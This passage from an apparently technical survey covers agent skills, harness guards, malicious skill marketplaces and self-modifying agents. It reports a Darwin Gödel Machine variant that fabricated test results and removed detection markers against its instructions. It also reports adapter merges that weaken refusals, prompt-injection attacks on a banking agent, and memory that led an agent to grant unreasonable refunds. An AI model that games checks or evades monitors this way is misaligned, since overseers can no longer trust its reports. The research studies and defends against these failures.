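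Zheng, Li and colleagues propose a guard in the harness that checks actions instead. It runs just before the agent sends information to someone, changes a stored record or executes code. The first check, F, is about information flow: whether this information may go to this recipient for this purpose, given where it came from and how sensitive it is. The second, U, is about authorisation: whether somebody has approved this particular action on this particular target. Each check returns 1 if the requirement is met, 0 if it is violated, or "unresolved". The action goes ahead only if

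F = 1 and U = 1

Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and GPT-5 interprets ambiguous evidence. If either check fails or is unresolved, the harness blocks the action, prompts for confirmation or reports an error. For the taxi claim, the guard would check for a manager's approval of that payment to that employee. A note that the amount is within the limit would fail the second check, whichever skill produced it.

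The guard avoids the counting problem because its workload depends on the number of actions. If the assistant makes twenty payments, the guard checks all twenty, whether the company has installed ten skills or 10,000, and nobody has to predict which skills will interact.

The researchers tested the guard in OpenClaw on the 72 recruiting tasks, with five models and the skills that had raised the violation rate. Violations fell from 65.28% of runs to 6.67%. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120 for each kind of violation.

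| Kind of violation | Violations without guard | Risky actions with guard | Blocked | Violations with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | 96 | 63 | 49 | 14 |
| Unauthorised changes | 78 | 49 | 43 | 6 |
| Unauthorised code | 61 | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Total | 235 | 139 | 115 | 24 |

The guard correctly blocked 115 of the 139 runs with a risky action, or 83%. Violations fell by 211 with the guard, but blocking can explain at most 115 of that reduction. In the other 221 guarded runs, the agent produced no effective risky action for the guard to block. Qwen3.6, for example, went from 40 violations to none with only two blocks. It is unclear from these counts whether the guard changed the agents' behaviour in some other way or the two sets of runs differed by chance.

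The guard seems to have interfered little with harmless work. On matching tasks where the agent had the authorisation it needed, the completion rate fell from 66.67% to 65.00%, or by 6 runs out of 360. The change was larger for some models. DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3 each completed 8.33 percentage points fewer tasks with the guard, while Qwen3.6 completed 8.33 points more. The guard wrongly blocked an action in 12 runs, all with the two models that did worse.

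All these tests involved one kind of office work and one harness. The researchers designed the guard around the four mechanisms they had already found, so it may be worse at detecting other kinds of failure. They tested it only with the added skills in place, so we don't know how much it would reduce the violation rate for ordinary skills.

Checks at the moment of action also have general weaknesses. The guard needs a record of where information came from, and that record may be incomplete after a model has paraphrased several documents into one paragraph. The guard can enforce only the rules it can access. It may approve a series of actions that are acceptable separately but harmful together, such as producing two reports that each omit names but reveal someone's salary when a reader compares them. It cannot check actions that bypass it. If the audit skill misses a false claim, the assistant's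 wrong answer may reach the employee without any action that the guard would examine.

### Refusals in merged models

A check on payments and outgoing files also does little when the harm is in the text of a reply. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request depends partly on its weights, and merging adapters changes those weights. In March 2026, Ding showed that merging adapters can make a model comply with many harmful requests, even if each adapter on its own leaves the model's refusals largely intact.

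Ding produced that failure deliberately, so it shows what is possible, not how often it happens by accident. But an ordinary adapter can also weaken refusals. In one of Ding's control tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 5.6% of a set of dangerous requests, and to 16.0% with a harmless coding adapter. This change is much narrower than emergent misalignment, and a test of coding ability would not reveal it.

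Merging the coding adapter with one other adapter gave a rate of 16.4%, and merging it with another gave 4.3%. Both of those other adapters came from Ding's deliberate attack, so this isn't a clean test of ordinary merging. The results do show that a merge can leave refusals unchanged or even strengthen them, and that the effect depends more on which adapters are merged than on merging itself.

Zhu and colleagues found a strong interaction between coding and safety adapters on code prompts, a case closer to ordinary practice. This interaction may or may not turn a refusal into an answer, but an engineer who merges a coding skill into a model has good reason to check that the model still refuses when it should.

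This check is much easier for a merged model than for a library of skills. A repository can't test every merge its users might make, but each user ends up with a single set of weights and can test that. They can send the same dangerous requests to the model before and after the merge and compare how often it complies. Adding harmless requests would show whether the merged model has started to refuse too much. If the harness switches between adapters instead of merging them, each adapter needs its own test.

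### What does inspection find in open marketplaces?

Inspecting single modules is still worthwhile, because many malicious skills do harm on their own. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. According to The Hacker News, 335 of these belonged to one campaign. At the time, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill.

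OpenClaw's founder responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill with more than three separate reports. The same month, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check all published skills (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). OpenClaw says that ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has become malicious. OpenClaw warns users that a clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

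Other counts from the same marketplace are much lower than Koi's. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 malicious skills, confirmed by hand, in data from February 2026. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues' *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives a later count from ClawHub's own automated review. The security company ESET searched more widely, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

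| Source of the count | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ClawHub's automated review | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET | March to May | nearly 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |

These figures don't show that scanning reduced the share of malicious skills from 11.9% to 0.3%, because the counts used different definitions and methods. Koi, Snyk and ESET also all sell security products. Between March and May, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but their share fell from about 1% to 0.3% because the number of skills it had scanned grew even faster. Koi also raised its count to 824 as the marketplace expanded.

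More recent figures are harder to compare. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) mentions a study in which the company analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, but doesn't give the total number examined.

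A small number of malicious skills can still reach many users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) reports that one family of malicious skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, had been installed more than 1.7 million times. One person can account for several installations, so the number of users may be lower.

Whether a skill is flagged also depends on the scanner. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in the files, static analysis searches for risky patterns in the code and text, and Nvidia's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. The table shows how many skills each scanner flagged, grouped by the marketplace's final verdict.

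| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% had a warning from only one. VirusTotal found most of the malicious skills but few of the suspicious ones, and SkillSpector did the opposite. For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner raised a warning, and the marketplace relied on other information, such as where the skill came from. GPT-5.5 gave almost all the final verdicts, and no human checked them, so the table is better evidence of how much the scanners disagree than of which one is right.

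Many of the warnings concern what a skill is allowed to do, which may be legitimate. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave the skill the highest risk score, 100, because it uses the login from the user's desktop app, but the marketplace judged it clean because it discloses this. Another skill, which controls a Roku television device, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and does what it claims, but the marketplace marked it as suspicious because it also accepts commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose.

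Better detectors will help, though good results on a benchmark may not carry over to a marketplace. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that runs on small language models. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the malicious skills and raises few false alarms, was 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on a third made up of confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces. The study excluded behaviour that appears only when a skill runs, such as the unauthorised taxi payment, and none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes such behaviour either.

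## How does an agent rewrite its own modules?

A scanner checks a skill as it is on the day of the scan. If the office assistant can edit its own files, it might add a line to the audit skill after the March audit, such as "receipts from the Berlin office use a comma as the decimal point". The next audit then follows a version of the skill that no scanner has checked. Self-modification means any change an agent makes to its own memory, skills, personality, harness code or weights.

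| What changes | Who or what approves it | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and skill files | An automatic test or a second model | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Restore the old file |
| Personality file | The user, or nobody if the agent can write to the file | Until someone edits the file | Restore the old file |
| Harness code | A benchmark | As long as that version runs | Go back to an earlier version |
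| Weights | Test questions about the new material | As long as the model uses those weights | Unload the adapter or restore saved weights |

### Skills that an agent writes for itself

The smallest change is a note in memory, which the harness loads into later contexts. The line about Berlin receipts could be such a note, because it records a fact. A skill records a procedure, so a mistake in it can affect every step of a task.

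*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs and keeping the ones that worked. Its base model, GPT-4, never changed. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program for it. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any messages and errors. In one case, the message was that the agent needed two more planks to make a stick. In another, the error showed that the game has no acacia axe, so GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden one.

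A separate GPT-4 run then checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests changes. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. If the check passes, the harness stores the program in a library with a short description. For later tasks, the harness retrieves the five programs that seem most relevant, and new programs can build on old ones.

After 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager had found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier method. Without the second GPT-4 run to check the results, the number of items fell by 73%. The library mattered more as the tasks got harder. It made little difference to wooden and stone tools, but it cut the average number of rounds needed to make an iron tool from 29 to 21. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The check was sometimes wrong. For example, it did not count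 spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

Newer systems also maintain the skills they have stored. *Selm* (2026) lets the agent add, edit or delete a skill, and raise or lower its confidence in one. *SkillsVote* (2026) divides the record of a run into subtasks and works out which skill the agent used in each and what caused the result. It then adds only successful, reusable discoveries to the library. *EvoTER* (2026), a system for robots and other embodied agents, changes its library only if the proposed change passes validation. The researchers then freeze the library and test it on tasks that were not used to write or choose the skills.

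Testing a skill before storing it seems important. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) compared several ways for agents to build their own skills and found that methods based on real runs and repeated feedback worked best. This fits the SkillsBench result that skills written without attempting the task made later sessions worse. *WikiSkill* (2026) keeps the raw records of runs, the knowledge gathered from them and the finished skills in separate layers. It reports better results than using no skills in most combinations of model and benchmark, and the gains were generally larger for larger models.

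A new skill, however good, helps only if the agent opens it. In *EvoHarnessBench*, training on the tasks with GEPA, which rewrites an agent's prompts, raised the share of available skills that GPT-5 used, but only to 31%. Adding skills caused little direct interference, but a large library made it harder for agents to learn from experience, because that experience was spread over many irrelevant skills.

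People can undo a change to a skill file fairly easily by restoring an old version, unless other skills depend on that skill. If Voyager removed a faulty program for making sticks, every later program that calls it could stop working.

### Who may edit the personality file?

The rules for personality files can be less clear. Nous Research tells users to edit SOUL.md to make a lasting change to Hermes Agent's personality. Hermes creates a starter file if there isn't one and never overwrites an existing one. But the documentation doesn't specify whether the agent itself may edit SOUL.md with its ordinary file tools. If it may, a remark like "stop being so formal" could lead to a permanent change when the user only meant the current conversation.

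A temporary personality is easier to undo. The command "/personality none" removes it from the next message onwards and leaves SOUL.md unchanged. However, older versions of Hermes could bring back a personality that the user had switched off, so the upgrade clears the saved choice once.

Hermes's scan of SOUL.md for malicious instructions would probably miss an edit that only makes the assistant more agreeable. A stricter harness could make the file read-only and let the agent suggest changes for the user to approve.

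### From proof to testing

An agent that edits its harness can change much more, including which tools it has and what the model reads. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with a set of axioms, which are formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function that assigns a value to outcomes. According to *2006* (2007), a later overview by Schmidhuber, the axioms also include whatever the designer knows about the environment. One part of the program searches for proofs. In simplified form, it has to prove that

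expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the program might find later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice available, given the axioms and the utility function. The program may even replace the part that searches for proofs.

The office assistant would have to prove, from axioms that describe the language model and next year's receipts, that a new way of reading receipts will improve its future audits. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool that runs tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

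They replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with a single coding agent that has a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task on which the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
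3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on more.

The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. The score affects how likely an agent is to become a parent later. If a is an agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

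w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives unpromising changes a chance to lead to better agents. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

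After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. Later agents could replace a single passage in a file, while the first could only overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best.

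The table compares the full system with three simpler versions. The scores are from the benchmark subsets used during the search, so the Polyglot figures differ from those for the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
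| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change made all later progress harder. Letting improved agents make the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, although much of the overall gain was possible without this. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result seems fairly stable. The SWE-bench run would be expensive to repeat. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the first agent made all the changes.

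A benchmark is a weaker check than a proof, because an agent can raise its score without doing what the researchers wanted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this happen when they used the system to fix a different problem, in which the coding agent sometimes made up output from tools it had not run, including passing test results. They detected the made-up output using markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually ran a tool.

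One variant reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two changes, but it did so by removing the markers that the detector relied on, without solving the problem. It did this even though the instructions prohibited changing the markers and the researchers had hidden the detector's code. This kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see that code.

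### Improving the way an agent improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it chooses parents or how it turns a failed task into a suggestion. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two of the later systems that changed parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do as a group. An agent that scores 30% but leads to versions that score 50% would be a better parent than one that scores 40% and leads to no improvement. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

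In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. They argue that the earlier design works for coding because fixing a program and fixing an agent require the same skill. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent is therefore a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit both the task agent and itself. The base model, the method for choosing parent agents and the tests stay fixed.

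The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the second, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. In the final test, the agents had to write one for a new kind of movement that they hadn't practised. The scores are medians of five runs, each with 100 rounds.

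| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss would score about 0.5. A fairer baseline is a reviewing agent that other researchers built by hand, which scored 0.630. Hyperagents also did slightly better than the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand, but neither difference was statistically significant. The main benefit is that nobody had to adapt the system to each kind of task.

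Early changes to the paper-review agent mostly altered its personality, for example by telling it to be "rigorous". Later versions replaced this with a multi-stage procedure that included checklists and decision rules. The meta agents also wrote tools for themselves, including a score tracker and a memory of lessons from earlier rounds. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, and suggested combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of version 64.

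To find out whether these improvements were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. They froze the meta agent and measured the gain after 50 rounds:

gain = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

The gain was 0.630 when both the meta agent and the task agent were transferred, 0.620 with only the meta agent, 0.100 with only the task agent and 0.0 with neither. So almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent's improvement procedure. However, the agents again started from zero, so part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format.

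The transfer mainly gave the agents a head start rather than a higher final score. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with the transferred parts reached 0.640 and agents without them reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The gains were smaller when the starting agent already worked. Given a grader that other researchers had built, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

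### A model that writes its own training data

All of these systems leave the base model's weights alone. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own training. In the main experiment, the model reads a short factual passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This list is called a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list:

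θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. The researchers tried five self-edits for each passage and rewarded the one that improved the answers most. Further training made the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

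| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's first attempts at statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and statements by the model after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Most of the gain came from training on its content expressed in other ways, and SEAL trained a small model to write these versions about as well as GPT-4.1 did.

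In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including the learning rate and ways of rotating or resizing the examples. After SEAL training, its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before. But the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so these figures represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

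SEAL's main weakness is that new updates damage old ones, as happened with skills trained in one shared adapter. As SEAL updated a model on one passage after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. The training doesn't reward the model for remembering earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a regression gate that tests each update for forgetting and rejects or scales down those that cause too much.

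An engineer can undo the latest update by restoring the saved weights. Removing an older update while keeping the later ones is much harder, because the later ones started from weights that already included it. Approval is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

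### Which changes work with another model?

Companies replace their base models often, so an improvement that works with only one model may not be useful for long. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agents from their two runs and swapped in other models.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent (%) | Improved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
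| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The changes from the SWE-bench run clearly helped other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search. The changes from the Polyglot run added 16.5 points with o3-mini but only a little over one point with either Claude model, possibly because they mostly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have. The researchers describe both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, which seems too generous for Polyglot.

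The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed for Polyglot. The agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Skills stored as files seem to transfer fairly well. *WikiSkill* reports that they work across models and model families, and that skills developed by another model can be better than an agent's own. Voyager's skill library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent, in a new Minecraft world. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. Both agents used GPT-4, so this shows that the skills worked in another harness but doesn't test whether they work with another model.

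A change to the weights is the hardest kind to transfer to another model, because an adapter fits only models with matching matrices and its corrections depend on the original weights. The text used to train the adapter is easier to transfer. In the SEAL experiments, training on statements written by GPT-4.1 raised Qwen's accuracy on single passages to 46.3%, so a company could keep the self-edits and use them to train its next model.

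## Do safety and earlier abilities survive when an agent rewrites itself?

A company that carries its agent's edits over to a new model also carries over any damage they did. An edit that improves the office assistant's audits might also make it worse at a task it used to handle well, or less likely to refuse a fraudulent request. According to an argument that predates today's language models, a rational agent would protect at least its own goals from such damage.

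### Would an agent protect its own goals?

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, considered an agent with a utility function U. Before the agent changes itself, it predicts what the new version would do and judges the result by the U it has now. It makes the change only if

expected U with the new version > expected U with the present version

Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals in most cases. For example, an assistant that values only accurate audits would reject a version of itself that valued popularity with the staff, because that version would produce fewer accurate audits. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent with preferences about what its own goals should be.

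An agent that wants to keep its goals also has to know that the new version will pursue them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, showed why this is hard for an agent that relies on proofs, as the Gödel Machine does. Suppose the agent acts only after it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. Its successor would follow the same rule with the same T. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true. If □φ means "T proves φ", the principle for a statement φ is

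□φ → φ

According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T can also prove φ itself. An agent that uses T and could prove this principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. The agent could still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system reliable. But that successor could only approve a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered them only a partial solution. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

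Neither argument fits the office assistant well. Omohundro's agent has one utility function and checks every change against it, whereas the assistant's goals are spread over the base model's weights, the personality file, the audit skill and the memory, and no part of the agent combines them. A model that rewrites the audit skill typically works from records of failed tasks and a score. If the rule about receipts doesn't affect the score, the procedure doesn't penalize dropping it. The base model might still flag a particular edit, but only if its training happened to make it do so.

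Löb's theorem doesn't stop such an agent either, because the agent accepts changes based on test results instead of proofs. Without proofs, it has no guarantee that its goals will survive, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

### Safety before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changed when agents updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). In the memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down lessons from three rounds of software repair tasks. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B to make it better at programming problems. The researchers then sent both agents harmful coding requests. The table shows the share of requests each agent refused and the share on which the attack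 succeeded.

| What changed | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Succeeded before (%) | Succeeded after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

Neither experiment changed the base models' weights, and the agents had practised only on ordinary programming tasks. The memory experiment used an empty memory as its comparison, so we can't tell whether these particular lessons weakened the refusals or any long text about coding would have done the same. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the starting rate.

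The cause is clearer for the workflow. The optimised version produced three answers and had a model combine them, a common and harmless-looking way to improve code. On harmful requests, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer. In one case, it preferred a program that communicated with an attacker's server to one that only printed a simulation. Adding a safety warning to this step lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 83.1% to 77.5%.

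To test tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second gave it a chance to use the tool where that could be dangerous, such as on an archive that might overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a security flaw or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment didn't compare these agents with agents that write new code each time, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reusing tools.

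### One bad edit or many small ones?

An agent that rewrites itself can become less safe gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues let two 7-billion-parameter models generate their own training tasks for 200 steps, tested their safety every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, a partial recovery.

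By contrast, the safety of a customer service agent with a growing memory was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had since learned to associate refunds with good ratings. That one memory seems to have caused most of the decline, although the researchers used only 10 test questions at each point.

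Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, studied the loss of earlier abilities, which they call capability erosion. Part of their analysis explains why small updates to weights can be deceptive. Suppose the weights already minimise the loss on old tasks, so that a tiny step in any direction makes almost no difference. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss, η is the step size and H describes how sharply the old loss curves, one training step changes the old loss by approximately

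(η²/2) gᵀHg

Because η is squared, ten equal steps in the same direction raise the old loss about 100 times as much as one step. If the first step adds 0.01, the tenth adds 0.19 and the total increase is 1.00. Comparing each version only with the one before it would never show an increase of more than 0.19. The formula assumes a smooth loss function, so it is only an analogy for written skills.

Written skills can also disappear simply because the library that stores them is full. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and kept its skills in a library of limited size. When the library was full, the system deleted the skills the agent had used least. As the tasks changed, new skills replaced older ones that were still useful. An office assistant with such a library could lose its year-end accounting skill before the next year-end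 because it rarely uses it.

Their remedy penalises or blocks changes to whatever earlier tasks depended on. For skills, it merges similar entries and protects ones that have often been useful. For weights, it adds a penalty for moving each parameter θᵢ away from its previous value, in proportion to its estimated importance Fᵢ:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,previous)²

The largest benefit was for workflows on a customer service benchmark, where the agents started from a workflow for simple tasks and adapted it to complex ones. With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the protected method ended at 52.8% on the simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for the ordinary method, and at 33.4% on the complex tasks, compared with 23.9%. The ordinary workflow had accumulated so many validation steps that it rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual.

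The other differences were much smaller. After the three maths subjects, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% on algebra with the ordinary method and 84.4% with protection. In the weight experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% and 30.5% respectively on anatomy questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. These scores were all taken after the changes, so they show how much protection helped but not how much the agent had lost. Yu and colleagues' graphs show declines over time for algebra and anatomy. Erosion therefore seems real, but it may be modest outside the workflow experiment.

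### Better at banking and easier to attack

Earlier abilities and safety can also move in opposite directions. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested agents in a simulated online bank using two methods, SkillOpt, which edits a written skill, and ReasoningBank, which stores lessons in memory. Both methods learned from the same 22 harmless runs by an agent based on Qwen 3.7 Flash, and the whole process was repeated three times. Li and Zhu then tested the agents on ordinary tasks and on tasks with a prompt injection, which is an attacker's instruction hidden in text that the bank's tools return.

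| Result (%) | Original agent | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74.1 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| Attacked runs in which the agent read the injected text | 82.0 | 94.3 | 80.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded once the agent had read the text | 60.5 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| Attacks that succeeded, out of all attacked runs | 49.6 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
| Attacked runs with an unauthorised change to an account | 58.3 | 68.5 | 59.5 |

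SkillOpt's agent became slightly better at resisting injected instructions, but it also read them more often. The attack's overall success rate is how often the agent read the instructions multiplied by how often it then followed them, or 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530. If the agent had read them only as often as before, the rate would have fallen to 0.820 × 0.562 = 0.461. The agent probably read them more often because the new skill told it to look at past transactions and referenced files before acting. This is sensible advice for banking work, but attackers can also leave instructions in those files.

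The rise in successful attacks is the least certain of these results, because it occurred in only two of the three repetitions. Ordinary performance, contact with injected text and unauthorised changes rose in all three. ReasoningBank improved ordinary performance even more without increasing contact with injected text, so ability can improve without a large loss of safety. Li and Zhu ran only one round of learning, so their audit can't show whether the harm would accumulate.

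A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, had a much lower attack success rate, at 19.5% of runs, but it also completed only 31.9% of ordinary tasks. Its stored examples used a text format for actions that the harness couldn't execute, and the agent called no tools in 380 of 540 runs. Removing the formatting tags raised ordinary task completion to 75.6% and attack success to 57.5%. Safety tests therefore need to be paired with ordinary tasks, because otherwise an edit that breaks the agent can look like a safety improvement.

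SkillOpt's edits had all passed a test before they took effect. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper about such tests, SkillOpt keeps an edit if and only if it raises the validation score. In the bank, that score measured only ordinary tasks. An edit could also pass despite losses on some tasks if the gains on others were larger. SkillOpt's agent solved 23 test cases that the original had failed and failed 10 that the original had solved. Some of those 10 may be noise, because the original agent's results differed in 10 of 135 comparisons between repeated runs.

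### Testing each edit

A regression gate is stricter, because it also checks whether a changed module still handles old tasks. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, built one for agents that work with medical records. After every 48 tasks, a model proposes up to four edits to the skill library. The system tests the current library and each edited one on 36 earlier tasks, with up to half from past failures and half from past successes. F is the number of past failures a library now solves, R is the number of past successes it now fails, and F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. An edit c is acceptable only if

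(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

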